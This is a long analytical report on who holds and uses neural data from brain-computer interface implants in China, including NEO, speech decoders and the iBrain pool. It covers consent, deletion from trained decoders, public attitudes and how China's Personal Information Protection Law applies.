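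Recordings from NEO's first patient have left his home. Liu and colleagues analysed nine months of them. A set of the trial's recordings has been on Zenodo, an online research repository, since July 2024. The entry, *Longterm epidural electrophysiology recordings of the NEO BCI system* (2024), also includes the first patient's brain responses to nerve stimulation. Access is restricted, so the depositors decide who may download the files. Once another researcher has a copy, neither the patient nor the hospital can delete it remotely.

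Hospitals need some of the data for treatment, and trial hospitals have to keep records that others can check. Doctors presumably use NEO's "clinical management software" to follow their patients, and it could carry anything from appointment notes to raw signals. The manufacturer also needs some data to repair faults and update the decoder. But an ordinary laptop could distinguish grasping from rest, so NEO has no technical need to send a continuous stream of recordings to the company's servers.

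Apart from BrainCo's privacy policy and the StairMed representative's remark about a "data flywheel", Chinese companies have disclosed little about who holds the data and what patients agreed to. Neuracle does not appear to have published where it stores recordings from NEO's commercial patients, which employees can open them, how long it keeps them or whether it trains decoders on them. The 14 patients may have received answers on paper, and the lack of published answers isn't evidence of misuse. The problem also extends well beyond China. *Implantable sensors in modern healthcare* treats commercial use, patients' access and long-term governance of the data as open questions for implanted sensors in general.

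A speech implant that relies on an outside language model sends data to another company. If the model is an assistant, its provider receives finished text. If the model helps with decoding, the provider may also receive the candidate sentences that the decoder rejected, some of which could be closer to what the patient meant. Neither use requires the raw signals. The provider can keep what it receives under its own terms, and a conversation that the patient clears from the screen may remain on the provider's servers. In its publicity for its "mind-to-AI" dialogue, NeuroXess did not say whether anyone outside the trial kept the text.

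A hospital could avoid the extra copy by running the language model itself. Yuan and colleagues' specially trained small model outperformed a much larger one, so keeping the text in the hospital, or even in the patient's home, would not necessarily make the decoding worse. The small model would take up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter and fit on one high-end graphics card.

### How much data an implant produces

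The size of a recording affects who can afford to keep it. To calculate it:

**bytes = channels × samples per second × bytes per sample × seconds**

NEO's trial sampled each channel 1,000 times per second. Assuming 2 bytes per sample, a 2.5-hour session with its eight channels produces 8 × 1,000 × 2 × 9,000 bytes, or 144 MB. Beinao-1, which has 128 channels, would produce about 22 GB if it ran all day at the same assumed rate. NeuroXess's speech trial sampled much faster, using 256 channels at 15,000 samples per second, so its nine hours of recordings would come to roughly 250 GB at 2 bytes per sample.

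These volumes of data are small enough to transmit and store easily, so their size doesn't protect patients. Even the 128-channel implant would need only about 2 megabits a second, less than many video streams, so a home internet connection could carry everything it recorded. An hour of decoded text at the speed of the NeuroXess trial would be only about 3,000 Chinese characters, or 9 kilobytes. A company might delete raw signals to save on storage, but it would have no such reason to delete the text.

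### iBrain

Huashan Hospital started an alliance called iBRAIN to pool recordings from inside the skull. The alliance's dataset is usually written iBrain. According to Science and Technology Daily's 2025 report on INSIDE's speech decoder, more than ten leading neurosurgery hospitals belong to the alliance, and Shanghai's science and technology commission supports it. The members convert recordings from different hospitals and devices to a common standard to share them. China Daily called Huashan's database the world's largest of its kind, whereas Science and Technology Daily described that as the alliance's goal. Xinhua calls iBrain an "EEG dataset", but the Chinese term also covers recordings from inside the skull, which the alliance set out to collect.

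Many of the people in iBrain's recordings were probably epilepsy patients. The patient in Science and Technology Daily's account had eight to ten thin electrodes inserted deep into the brain at Huashan. Doctors ordinarily use such electrodes to find the source of seizures. If most of the recordings were made this way, they come largely from people who went to hospital for epilepsy and never sought a BCI.

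Hospitals pass the recordings to technical teams, which analyse them and train algorithms on them. In the year to December 2025, Huashan worked with nearly ten BCI companies, and Xinhua reported that all the partner companies in its network could train their models on iBrain. INSIDE was one of those partners. The alliance wants iBrain to become an open platform for the whole field. Science and Technology Daily says iBrain could be used to study how the brain encodes movement and emotion, and perhaps one day what happens in the brain when someone makes art.

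Neither outlet reports how the patients agreed to this, who approves a company's request, or whether companies pay. It is also unclear whether the companies download the recordings or run their software on the hospitals' computers. If a company downloads the recordings, the hospital can ask it to delete its copy but will struggle to check that it did. If the company trains its decoder on the hospital's computers, the hospital can log every use of the recordings and cut off access, but the company still keeps the trained decoder.

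DABI, an American repository of recordings from inside the skull, is more open about its contents. Its *Data Archive for the BRAIN Initiative* lists 1,640 participants, 123 projects and 11 terabytes of data. One 128-channel implant recording continuously would produce 11 terabytes in about 16 months, on the assumptions above. Huashan does not appear to have published similar figures for iBrain. DABI's site also carries a notice that the repository is under review and may change to comply with directives from the US administration. In any country, the rules of a shared dataset can change long after people have contributed to it.

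ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) reports that China's regulator has approved a technical standard for BCI devices that covers AI processing of brain recordings, including how developers annotate, store and provide access to them. It takes effect on 1 September 2027. Its stated purpose is to fix inconsistent datasets and development processes, so it may do more to improve the quality of pooled recordings than to strengthen patients' consent to their use.

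### Why deleting recordings may not change the decoder

Suppose ten patients each contribute one number, the strength of their signal when they imagine grasping something, and a decoder stores only the average. Nine patients contribute 10 and the tenth contributes 20, so the average is 11. If the hospital deletes the tenth patient's file, the decoder still uses 11. Restoring the average to 10 requires either the other nine files or a record of what the tenth patient contributed.

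Neural networks are harder to correct. During training, software gives the network some examples, measures its error and adjusts its settings a little:

**new settings = old settings − step size × gradient of the error**

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. It depends on the network's current settings, which depend on all the earlier examples. One patient's recordings therefore alter what the network learns from the next patient's, and the developer cannot simply subtract them afterwards. The reliable remedy is to train the network again without that patient, which takes time and money and works only if the developer still has everyone else's recordings. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, are faster, but it is difficult to verify that they have removed everything. If other companies have built decoders on a shared model, those decoders need correcting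 too.

The remaining influence may do the patient no harm. Nobody could tell from the number 11 that one patient had a value of 20, and whether someone can extract more from a real decoder is a security question. Some patients will still object to a company profiting from their recordings after they have left. If a decoder was trained on a single patient, as NEO's was during its ten-minute calibration, the company can delete it along with the recordings. With a pooled model, the company can truthfully say it has deleted a patient's data while still benefiting from it.

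### Consent from the trial to the end of the company

Because most people with Chinese implants received them in research, the document that matters most to them is a trial consent form. The form covers brain surgery, so a patient may pay little attention to the clauses about data. Reviewers may also give those clauses little attention. *A Study on hot ethical issues of brain-computer interface in multiple application scenarios* (Zheng and Xia, 2025) cites a neurosurgeon at Tiantan Hospital in Beijing who said that ethics committees concentrate on safety when they review human trials of invasive BCIs. Ienca, Valle and Raspopovic (2025), in *Clinical trials for implantable neural prostheses*, ask how researchers should design trials for implants that collect and process data as well as treating the patient.

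Some participants start to worry about their data only after the research is under way. Buckwalter, a participant in an American implant study, told The Record that as the researchers learned more about when and how his individual neurons fired, he had second thoughts about the lack of specific protections in the form he had signed. He now wants the right to access and own his data. Recordings can also outlast a trial by decades. The woman in NeuroXess's speech trial had her electrodes for 13 days, but her recordings can last indefinitely.

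Commercial patients deal with a manufacturer as well as a hospital, and they may use the device for the rest of their lives. Agreeing to the operation doesn't settle what data a software update may collect five years later. Yaeger (2026) argues in *To Use Your Brain, First Accept the Terms and Conditions* that US law is inadequate for commercial BCIs, even though Colorado and California already class neural data as sensitive. Neuracle's terms for NEO's commercial patients do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't compare them with the trial's.

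Reusing the data to train AI may produce something far from anything the patient had in mind. Unlike someone who can leave a question blank on a questionnaire, a patient with an implant can't choose which signals the electrodes pick up. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a literature review, found this concern in several articles. Other articles compared consent to the future use of brain data with accepting online terms and conditions without reading them. With iBrain, for example, a patient who agreed to a study of speech might well object to research on emotion, and in some cases nobody had thought of the later use when the patient signed.

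Asking patients again for each new use would solve this, but it would exclude those who have died, moved away or stopped answering. *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* describes the European Union moving towards a different approach, with rules that allow secondary uses of health data without explicit consent. Chinese law is a separate matter, but a hospital would need to explain either approach to patients before surgery.

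Withdrawal can mean several things, and a consent form should specify which it offers. The patient may want recording to stop, which is easy with NEO. They may want the hospital to delete its old recordings, which requires the hospital to know where every copy went. They may also want developers to stop using models trained on those recordings, which may be impractical for the reasons above. A form could fairly offer to prevent future training but not to undo past training, as long as patients know this before they contribute anything.

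Removing the implant stops new recording but does not delete the existing recordings or the patient's personal decoder. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* that many brain implants fail within their first year, so patients may face this sooner than they expect. The decoder is of little use to a patient without the electrodes it was trained on, but the company may still value it and the recordings for research. Consent should therefore cover what happens to both after removal.

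If the company is sold, the buyer may acquire the recordings and decoders and want to use them differently. If the company fails, updates and repairs may stop, and the patient may need the decoder, the recordings and the implant's technical details so that another company can take over. A blanket promise to destroy everything on closure could leave someone with working electrodes and no software. It would be better for the hospital or another trusted party to hold a usable copy for the patient, and for any buyer to need fresh consent before using the data for something new.

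BCI researchers partly agree with this. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* cites a 2020 survey of BCI researchers in which 58 percent of respondents thought patients should be able to access their raw neural data at the end of a study. Most also wanted safeguards to prevent patients from donating or selling the data, which would give patients less control than the ownership Buckwalter wants.

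### Why a patient may be unable to refuse

In a hypothetical case, a NEO patient has used the glove every day for three years when the manufacturer announces that it will start using recordings to train new products, and that anyone who declines can no longer use the software. The patient could refuse by taking off the coil, but would lose the ability to pick up a glass of water. Switching to a competitor would probably require another operation, because the implant, the receiver and the decoder are designed to work together. Neuracle has not been reported to have done anything like this.

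The patient's "yes" in such a case is poor evidence of agreement, because it mainly shows how much the patient needs the glove. The pressure also grows over time, as the patient arranges work, care and daily routines around the device. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* gives growing dependence as one reason to revisit consent regularly rather than obtain it only once. The paper covers psychiatric BCIs, which can affect mood and identity, but its argument about dependence also applies to a glove.

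Asking for consent more often doesn't help if patients who refuse lose the device. The manufacturer would also have to separate the data it needs to run the implant from the data it wants for other purposes, and keep the implant working for patients who refuse those other uses. This should be straightforward for NEO, whose decoding can run locally. It is harder for a speech implant if the company improves everyone's decoder by training on everyone's recordings, because a patient who opts out still benefits from other patients' recordings.

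### Five gaps and the case for pooling data

The fullest recent analysis of these problems is a paper by Julian Sandbrink of Harvard Medical School and Michael Young of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. *Communications Medicine* published it on 27 July 2026. They examined American and European rules, including the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and identified five areas in which data from implanted BCIs may lack full protection. Mass General Brigham's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* (2026) lists them:

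- too much reliance on conventional de-identification
- the scope of patients' control and rights
- consent practices that may run separate decisions together
- few guardrails against misuse
- unclear ownership

Each of these problems also arises in China. Conventional de-identification removes names and similar details, but NEO has so few commercial patients that an age and a year of injury might identify one of them. Patients' rights may cover the raw signals but not the decoder. If one signature covers the surgery, the study and the sharing of recordings with companies, the patient can't decide on each separately. Guardrails matter most after the data leaves the hospital, when the patient can no longer see who is using it. Ownership is unclear partly because a patient, a hospital and a company all contribute to a trained decoder.

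Sandbrink and Young propose ways for researchers, clinicians, regulators and developers to address the gaps. They aim to protect privacy and autonomy without holding back medical progress as the devices spread. The obvious remedy for consent is to ask patients to decide separately on the operation, the data needed to run the device, and each kind of reuse. A contract could address ownership by listing who may copy, use, sell and delete each type of data, which would be more useful to a patient than a statement that the data is "theirs".

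Developers have a serious argument for pooling patients' data. Training a decoder from scratch takes hours of a patient's effort, and one that has already learned from many people may need much less. Models pretrained on large collections of electrical brain recordings have worked for people and hospitals not in the training data, sometimes with only a few labelled examples. For someone with ALS who tires quickly, a shorter calibration could determine whether the implant is usable. Bettelheim cites a warning from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, that new rules giving patients more control could make it harder for developers to improve their decoders.

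INSIDE's results are the main Chinese evidence for pooling data, but they are weaker than they appear. The company's system drew on iBrain's recordings, and Science and Technology Daily says it went from 54 training characters to nearly 2,000 because it can extrapolate at a ratio of 1 to 36. But the system identifies 10 initials and 15 finals, which can combine into as many as 150 syllables, and most Mandarin syllables correspond to several characters. Much of the ratio therefore comes from the structure of the language. The company's reported 83 percent accuracy also covers only about half of Mandarin's initials. To show how much the pooled data helped, INSIDE would need to compare the same patients' results with and without it.

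Pooling probably does help, then, but nobody has publicly measured how much it helps these patients. It also doesn't require every company to have a copy of every recording. *TrustBCI* (2026) describes a platform for exchanging BCI data between institutions, whose datasets are often isolated, in incompatible formats and under strict privacy constraints. One general approach is to send the model to each hospital, train it there and share only the changes to its settings. Those changes can still reveal something about the recordings, and patients still need to agree to the training. But the hospital keeps the recordings, so if a patient withdraws, it can exclude their data from all future training without having to track down copies.

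### What patients and the public want

Interviews with people who use neurotechnology suggest that many would share their neural data under certain conditions. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports interviews with 16 patients and research participants. Eight said they would prefer their neural data to be de-identified before it went to outside parties such as companies or government agencies. Two thought only the treating physician should have access to identifiable data.

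A 63-year-old woman with an invasive device said she trusted the company she already dealt with but worried about her data being shared beyond it. That distinction would matter for iBrain, because a patient may trust Huashan but know nothing about its partner companies. Another participant feared "some kind of persecution" and pointed out that few people had undergone the same procedure. The sample is small, and the eight who didn't mention de-identification may not have thought of it.

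The UK has consulted the public in a more structured way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, commissioned the innovation foundation Nesta to run a citizens' jury, in which a small group of people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* (2026) describes the process. Nesta recruited 20 people who broadly reflected the UK population. They met online three times over two weeks in March 2026, watched videos, questioned specialists and voted on priorities.

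Most jurors knew little about neurotechnology at first but soon became enthusiastic, especially about medical uses. They were comfortable with devices whose users control their own data. Many opposed using brain data to monitor employees' or students' concentration, partly because it is hard to withdraw consent from an employer or a teacher. Jurors also wanted limits on the use of brain data for advertising and for automated decisions about services such as insurance. Most opposed a blanket ban on the technology.

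The jurors found ordinary terms and conditions too dense and wanted simple opt-in choices. Freedom of choice and control were their top two priorities for trustworthy devices, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). One juror suggested letting people give or change consent retroactively. But jurors thought strict design requirements, such as encryption and storing data on the device, were more realistic than expecting people to work through complicated consent forms. They supported anonymising brain data as soon as a device collects it, though some recognised that this could make the data less useful for medical research.

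A jury of 20 can show what people think after hearing the arguments, but not how common those views are in the population. The jury mainly considered consumer products, and a healthy person judging a sleep headband has less to lose by refusing than someone who can't speak without an implant. The preference for local storage probably applies to implant patients better than most of the findings, since local storage requires no effort from the patient and doesn't have to make the device less useful.

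There is much less evidence from China. Between April and September 2024, Zheng and Xia interviewed specialists at Tiantan Hospital, the companies BrainCo and Jixieji, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. They divided BCIs by purpose and found that the main concerns about medical BCIs were safety, effectiveness and informed consent, while "brain privacy" was a concern for those used in games, entertainment and education. That division fits NEO reasonably well but not the speech implants, which are medical devices yet can reveal more than most headsets.

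Zheng and Xia did not interview patients. Their closest evidence of public opinion was a remark by the head of Jixieji, which sells a device that it says can record and reconstruct dreams. He said market research had found that the great majority of people were willing to try it, while a small number worried about mind control or exposing too much brain data. He gave no sample size, and a company selling the device is a poor source on how many people object to it. The roughly 120 people in China who have lived with an implant could say far more about what they would accept, but the published evidence includes almost nothing about their views on data.

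## Applying China's data protection law

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, does not mention brains or implants, but it already answers many of the questions that news outlets asked about NEO. It is fairly clear about recordings and decoded words, but much less clear about the decoders that companies train on them. *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (Creemers and Webster, 2021) provides the Chinese original alongside an English translation that differs from it in two places that matter for implants.

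### Whether brain recordings are personal information

Article 4 of the PIPL covers all recorded information "related to identified or identifiable natural persons". The definition depends on whom the information relates to, so a recording in a patient's file qualifies even if nobody has decoded it, and so do grasp commands and decoded sentences. If a speech implant also picked up what visitors said to the patient, the recording could be personal information about the visitors too.

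The law does not cover anonymised data, but data counts as anonymised only if it is impossible to identify the person and impossible to reverse the process. If someone could still identify the person using extra information, the data is only de-identified, and the law still applies. A hospital that replaces names with code numbers and keeps the key has therefore only de-identified its recordings.

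Removing the key may not be enough either. *A Research on the Use and Protection of Brain-Computer Interface Data* (Chen Tinglang, 2026) cites an experiment in which software identified people almost perfectly from their brain's electrical response to a single type of stimulus. Chen calls such a pattern a "brainprint" and argues that replacing names and ID numbers leaves it intact. The experiment used stimuli chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't show that recordings from NEO's eight contacts could be used to identify anyone during ordinary use. Still, the result makes it risky for a company to call brain recordings anonymous just because they carry no names.

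A decoder is harder to classify. A personal decoder like NEO's, stored under the patient's name, relates to an identifiable person about as directly as a voiceprint does. If a decoder is trained on hundreds of people, the company has a good argument that it is anonymous, but only if nobody can recover an individual's data from it. The PIPL has no provision on trained models, so a regulator or court would have to settle the question, probably with technical evidence.

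### Whether the data is sensitive

The law sets stricter duties for handling sensitive personal information. Under Article 28, information is sensitive if its leak or illegal use could easily violate someone's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The English translation uses "grave harm", but the Chinese text has no word for "grave", so the threshold is lower than English readers might think. The article's examples include biometrics, medical and health data, financial accounts and location tracking. Wang Yuan (2022), a legal researcher at Tsinghua University, warned that this combination of a general test and a list was vague and might miss new kinds of data created by technology. Neural data, for example, isn't on the list.

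The medical category is the simplest basis for treating implant patients' data as sensitive. Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024) summarises a guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee. Under the guide, personal information is sensitive if medical services collect or generate it during diagnosis, treatment or rehabilitation. NEO's recordings fit that description well. The guide also treats disability as sensitive, and using NEO reveals that a person has a spinal cord injury. Trial recordings are slightly less certain to qualify. The woman in NeuroXess's speech trial had electrodes for her epilepsy, but she read characters aloud for research, and a company might argue that those recordings did not come from a medical service.

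Brain signals fit the biometrics category less well. The guide's examples include faces, voiceprints and gait, but not brain signals. Brain signals would probably count as biometric data if a company used them to recognise people, but would not if it used them to detect a grasp.

Decoded text may qualify as sensitive only under the general harm test, which covers information outside the listed categories. According to CMS's *China Releases Practical Guide for Identifying Sensitive Personal Information*, an earlier national standard listed the contents of communications and web browsing history as sensitive, but the new guide dropped both. If a patient uses an implant to send a message on WeChat, the company could therefore describe the text as an ordinary communication. A log of someone's private inner speech would be hard to describe that way, because a leak could easily humiliate them.

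CMS sets out the guide's method in four steps. A company considers whether misuse could easily cause harm, whether the guide lists the data, whether several harmless items become harmful when combined, and whether another law classes the data as sensitive. Suppose Neuracle has a log of the times when a patient grasped something. The log comes from rehabilitation, so it is on the list, but the guide lets a company treat listed data as ordinary if it has good evidence that misuse would do no harm. A bare list of times might meet that test. If the file also contained the patient's name, injury and address, it would almost certainly be sensitive under the third step.

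Whether brain signals count as sensitive is least certain for healthy users. The guide does not treat height, blood pressure or lung capacity as sensitive when they are unrelated to illness or treatment. A company selling EEG headbands for concentration could argue that its customers' brain signals are not sensitive for the same reason, and the harm test would be the only basis for rejecting that argument.

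A national standard on sensitive personal information, GB/T 45574-2025, has not resolved this. It took effect in late 2025 (law firms give 1 November, but the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported 1 December). Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) describes it as nonmandatory. According to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025), the standard essentially adopts the guide's list and keeps the harm test as the deciding factor. Neural data is not among the eight categories in *Standard for Security Requirements on Processing of Sensitive Personal Information*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

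### Who is responsible

The PIPL places most duties on the "handler", whoever decides why and how to process personal information. A hospital that records a patient for treatment is a handler. Neuracle becomes one if it decides to collect the same recordings to improve its products. When two handlers decide together, they must agree on how to divide their duties, but under Article 20 the patient can still enforce their rights against either one. This helps patients who don't know which organisation holds a particular file.

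A contractor that only follows a handler's instructions has fewer duties than the handler. For example, a speech implant might send candidate sentences to an outside language model and get back the most likely one. If the model's provider does nothing else with the text, it is an "entrusted person" under Article 21. It may use the text only as agreed, may not subcontract the work without permission, and must return or delete the text when the contract ends. If the provider also keeps the text to train its own models, it seems to be a handler, because it has chosen its own purpose for the data. The hospital would then need the patient's separate consent to share the text, after naming the provider and explaining what it will do with the text.

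The same rule creates a problem for iBrain, the pool of recordings that Huashan Hospital shares with BCI companies. A company that trains its own decoder on the pool seems to be a handler, so unless the recordings are anonymous, each patient should have been told the company's name and agreed to its use of the data. A consent form signed before the company joined could not have named it.

Preparations for a larger pool of data, a national BCI data centre in Shanghai, began on 5 December, according to *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation* (Wang, 2026). The centre will combine clinical and research data and offer the industry services such as training foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Lingang Laboratory leads the project, which will have a central platform, two further platforms in Shanghai and Beijing,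 and a network of connected sites. The laboratory, the hospitals and the companies that use the centre could all be handlers, depending on what each decides about the data. If hospitals contribute old recordings, they will also need to check what those patients agreed to, since few trial forms signed before the centre was planned are likely to mention it.

### Consent and the other legal grounds

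A handler needs one of the legal grounds in Article 13. Consent is the first, and others include a contract with the person, a statutory duty and a medical emergency. Neither scientific research nor a company's commercial interest is on the list, so both normally require consent unless another law or regulation provides a ground. The contract ground covers only what is necessary to fulfil the contract, which could include running NEO's glove but not training a different product on the patient's recordings.

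Article 29 requires "separate consent" for processing sensitive information, meaning that the patient agrees to that processing specifically and not as part of a larger package. It is not entirely clear how this requirement fits with the other legal grounds for processing. Article 13 waives consent when a contract makes the processing necessary, but Article 29 has no such exception. A cautious hospital would ask for separate consent even for the implant's basic operation. According to DLA Piper, the 2025 standard goes further and recommends separate consent for each purpose and function. A single signature covering surgery, research and sharing data with companies would fall well short of that recommendation.

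If a company changes its purpose, its methods or the kinds of data it collects, Article 14 requires it to obtain consent again, so it cannot make these changes just by rewriting its privacy policy after surgery. Under Article 22, a company that merges or goes bankrupt must tell patients who will receive their data, and the new holder takes on the same duties. If the new holder changes the purpose, the Chinese original requires it to obtain patients' consent again. The English translation only requires it to notify them again, which is much weaker protection for someone with a permanent implant.

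Article 16 limits the pressure to consent that comes from depending on a device. A company may not withdraw a product because someone refuses or revokes consent, unless it needs the data to provide the product. Neuracle would probably break this rule if it provided the glove only to patients who let it use their data to train new products. A speech implant company that improves a decoder shared by all its users would have a better defence, since it could argue that training is part of the service. The law gives no test for what is "necessary", so a patient would have to bring a complaint or lawsuit to find out whether the exception applies.

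Some patients cannot easily give consent. The PIPL has a special rule only for children under 14, whose parents or guardians decide for them. Chen argues that illness matters as much as age. He proposes that guardians decide for patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, and that the treating doctor help judge whether a paralysed or mentally ill patient can decide. If an implant later restores a patient's ability to communicate, Chen wants the handler to ask whether they wish to withdraw the guardian's consent.

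The PIPL does not specify who owns the data. In November 2026 the Communist Party journal Qiushi described a compliance director who produced a draft consent form with a section headed "ownership of neural data", in which all three boxes were blank. The director said that no single company could decide the matter, but that without clear rules patients were afraid to sign and investors were afraid to invest. Whichever box the company ticks, the PIPL gives patients control of their data through rights to see, copy, correct and delete it.

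### What patients can demand

The table shows how the main rules apply to an implant patient's data. Some answers are inferences from the law's general wording, because the law has no provisions on implants or decoders.

| Rule | Raw signals | Decoded output | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Yes, unless anonymised | Yes, unless anonymised | Yes if tied to one patient, unclear if pooled |
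| Sensitive | Yes, as medical data | Usually, as medical data or under the harm test | Probably if tied to one patient, unclear if pooled |
| Separate consent | Yes for reuse, debatable for running the device | Same as raw signals | Yes for training on recordings, unclear for later use of the result |
| Impact assessment | Yes, in advance | Yes, in advance | Yes, before training on recordings |
| Right to a copy | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
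| Right to correction | Yes, but rarely useful | Yes, including wrongly decoded words | Unclear |
| Right to deletion | Yes, after consent ends | Yes, after consent ends | Likely if tied to one patient, unclear if pooled |
| Limits on automated decisions | Apply if software uses the signals to judge the patient | Apply if software uses the output to judge the patient | Probably do not apply to decoding itself |

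Before processing sensitive data, a handler must assess whether its purpose is lawful and necessary, what the risks are, and whether its safeguards match them. It must keep the assessment report for at least three years but does not have to publish it. Neuracle and its hospitals may therefore have thorough assessments that patients have never seen.

Article 45 lets patients ask for a copy of their data, which the handler must provide promptly. It doesn't specify a format, so a company might comply with a file that only its own software can open. Patients can also have their data transferred to another handler if the transfer meets conditions set by the national cyberspace regulator. This might help someone switch to a competitor's implant, although it is doubtful whether the right extends to the decoder. If a handler refuses a request, it must explain why, and the patient can sue.

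A speech implant's language model sometimes produces the wrong words. If a hospital stores them in the patient's records, Article 46 gives the patient the right to have them corrected. Article 8 also requires handlers to avoid harming people through inaccurate data, which is a good reason to label decoded text as an estimate.

Deletion is the most difficult right to apply. Under Article 47, a handler must delete data when the patient withdraws consent or the purpose no longer requires it. If deletion is technically hard, the handler must stop doing anything with the data except storing and protecting it. If a decoder trained on pooled patient data counts as personal information and the company cannot remove one patient's influence, a literal reading of the article would force the company to stop using the decoder for everybody. The company could reply that the finished decoder remains lawful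 because, under Article 15, withdrawing consent does not affect earlier processing. The company probably has the better argument if nobody can extract the patient's data from the decoder, but the law does not settle the conflict.

Article 47 also requires deletion when a company stops providing its service. That protects users of most apps but could leave an implant patient without files they still need, so patients would be safer requesting copies while the company is still operating.

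The rules on automated decisions apply when software assesses a person's habits, interests, health or finances and makes a decision about that person. NEO's software decides whether to close a glove, which isn't really an assessment of the patient. The rules would clearly apply if an insurer's program read the glove's usage log and cut off payment. The patient could then demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

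### Penalties

For an ordinary violation, authorities can order corrections and confiscate unlawful income. A company that refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. For grave violations, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue, and authorities can also suspend the business and bar managers from senior posts. Five percent of revenue exceeds 50 million yuan only if a company's revenue is above 1 billion yuan, so the fixed sum is the greater threat to a young implant company.

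The rule on compensation may help patients more. If a handler's processing harms someone, Article 69 makes the handler pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This matters because a patient who cannot inspect the company's servers would struggle to prove fault. Prosecutors and approved consumer organisations can also sue when a violation affects many people.

Some duties depend on how many people's data a handler holds, which is a poor fit for implants. The 2025 standard recommends that handlers with sensitive data on more than 100,000 people appoint a data protection officer. Implant patients alone would not bring any company near that threshold, even though a company may hold thousands of hours of recordings from each patient.

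### Access by the state

The PIPL applies to government bodies as well as companies. A state body can process personal information without consent to carry out its statutory duties, but it must follow the powers and procedures in other laws and process no more than it needs. It must tell the person unless a law requires secrecy or telling them would impede its work, in which case the person also loses the right to see or copy the data. If a state body breaks these rules, its superiors or the data protection authorities are to order a correction under Article 68.

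The duty to hand over data comes mainly from two other laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, though the agencies must first obtain approval under strict procedures. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law. Both duties are general, so in principle they could cover a hospital's brain recordings.

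Critics of the intelligence law argue that its wording is so broad that a Chinese company could hardly refuse a request or tell anyone it had received one. Defenders, including Chinese officials, reply that the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits the duty to comply, and that the same law requires agencies to respect people's rights. The critics' worry is hard to dismiss, because written limits do little for a patient who never learns of the request and so cannot challenge it.

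An agency's legal power to obtain data is not evidence that it has used that power on an implant. What an agency could learn would depend on the device, and years of stored text from a speech implant would reveal far more than NEO's output. Article 19 requires handlers to keep data for the shortest time they need it. This may protect patients better than the notification rules, because agencies cannot obtain data that has already been deleted.

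Chen worries that officials and researchers who know state secrets may one day use BCIs, and that a leak of their data could harm national security. On that view, the state has its own reasons to want neural data well protected.

### Whether China has rules for neural data

A September 2026 staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a US advisory body, contrasts American policy with China's. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* claims that China has "no neural-data-specific privacy or security regulations to slow them down". The paper does not necessarily represent NSCEB's official position.

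The first part of the claim is right if "regulations" means binding national rules. Qiushi reached much the same conclusion two months later, describing China's existing provisions as mostly research ethics rules and local pilots. It mentioned that Shenzhen is exploring graded protection for brain data and separate written authorisation to collect it.

Some documents that are not laws do deal with BCI data. In March 2025, a Guangxi e-commerce federation issued a specification for collecting and storing it. Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) describes the device regulator's new standard for EEG datasets, which is mainly about data quality. Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* notes that China also has national ethics guidelines for BCI research, dating from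 2024. None of these documents gives patients new legal rights over their data.

The words "to slow them down" are misleading, because the PIPL already requires Chinese companies to obtain separate consent, assess risks and delete data on request. The EU also relies on general law. Its main privacy law covers neural data without naming it among its special categories, Chatellier (2025) writes for France's data protection regulator in *Neurodata, personal data like no other*. In the United States, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana regulate neural data, according to Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin (2026) in *The New Landscape of Neural Data Privacy Laws*. How much the PIPL slows Chinese companies depends on enforcement, which the commission's paper does not examine. The paper recommends giving American researchers a single point of access to neural and other biological data, so both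 countries see pooled data as an advantage.

A rule specific to neural data would change little for NEO's recordings, which already count as sensitive because they are medical data. It could do much more for healthy people who use headsets. It could also specify whether a decoder trained on pooled data counts as personal information, who may consent for someone who cannot communicate, and whether companies may sell neural data at all. The government may not need a new statute, because Article 62 of the PIPL already directs the cyberspace regulator to coordinate special rules for sensitive information and new technologies.

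### The debate among Chinese legal scholars

Chinese scholars broadly agree that neural data needs strong protection, but they disagree about whether to apply the existing law, amend it or create new rights. This is partly because they disagree about how much neural data differs from other personal information.

Chen works mostly within existing law and sorts BCI data by what it contains. Non-profit medical institutions could share encrypted health and biometric data with one another, but handlers outside medicine could not transfer it. Companies could store intimate information, such as someone's sexual orientation, only to run the device. They could keep signals for research for a limited period if nobody can yet decode them. His scheme leaves a gap for firms such as INSIDE, which trained its speech decoder on iBrain's recordings, because they work in medicine but are neither non-profit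 nor hospitals.

In *On the protection pathways for brain privacy in the context of BCI technology*, Zhao Yu (2026) divides the data into layers. Raw signals and basic physiological information would count as sensitive personal information, requiring separate consent and a system for certifying anonymisation. "High-level cognitive content", roughly what a person is thinking, would receive absolute protection as a matter of privacy.

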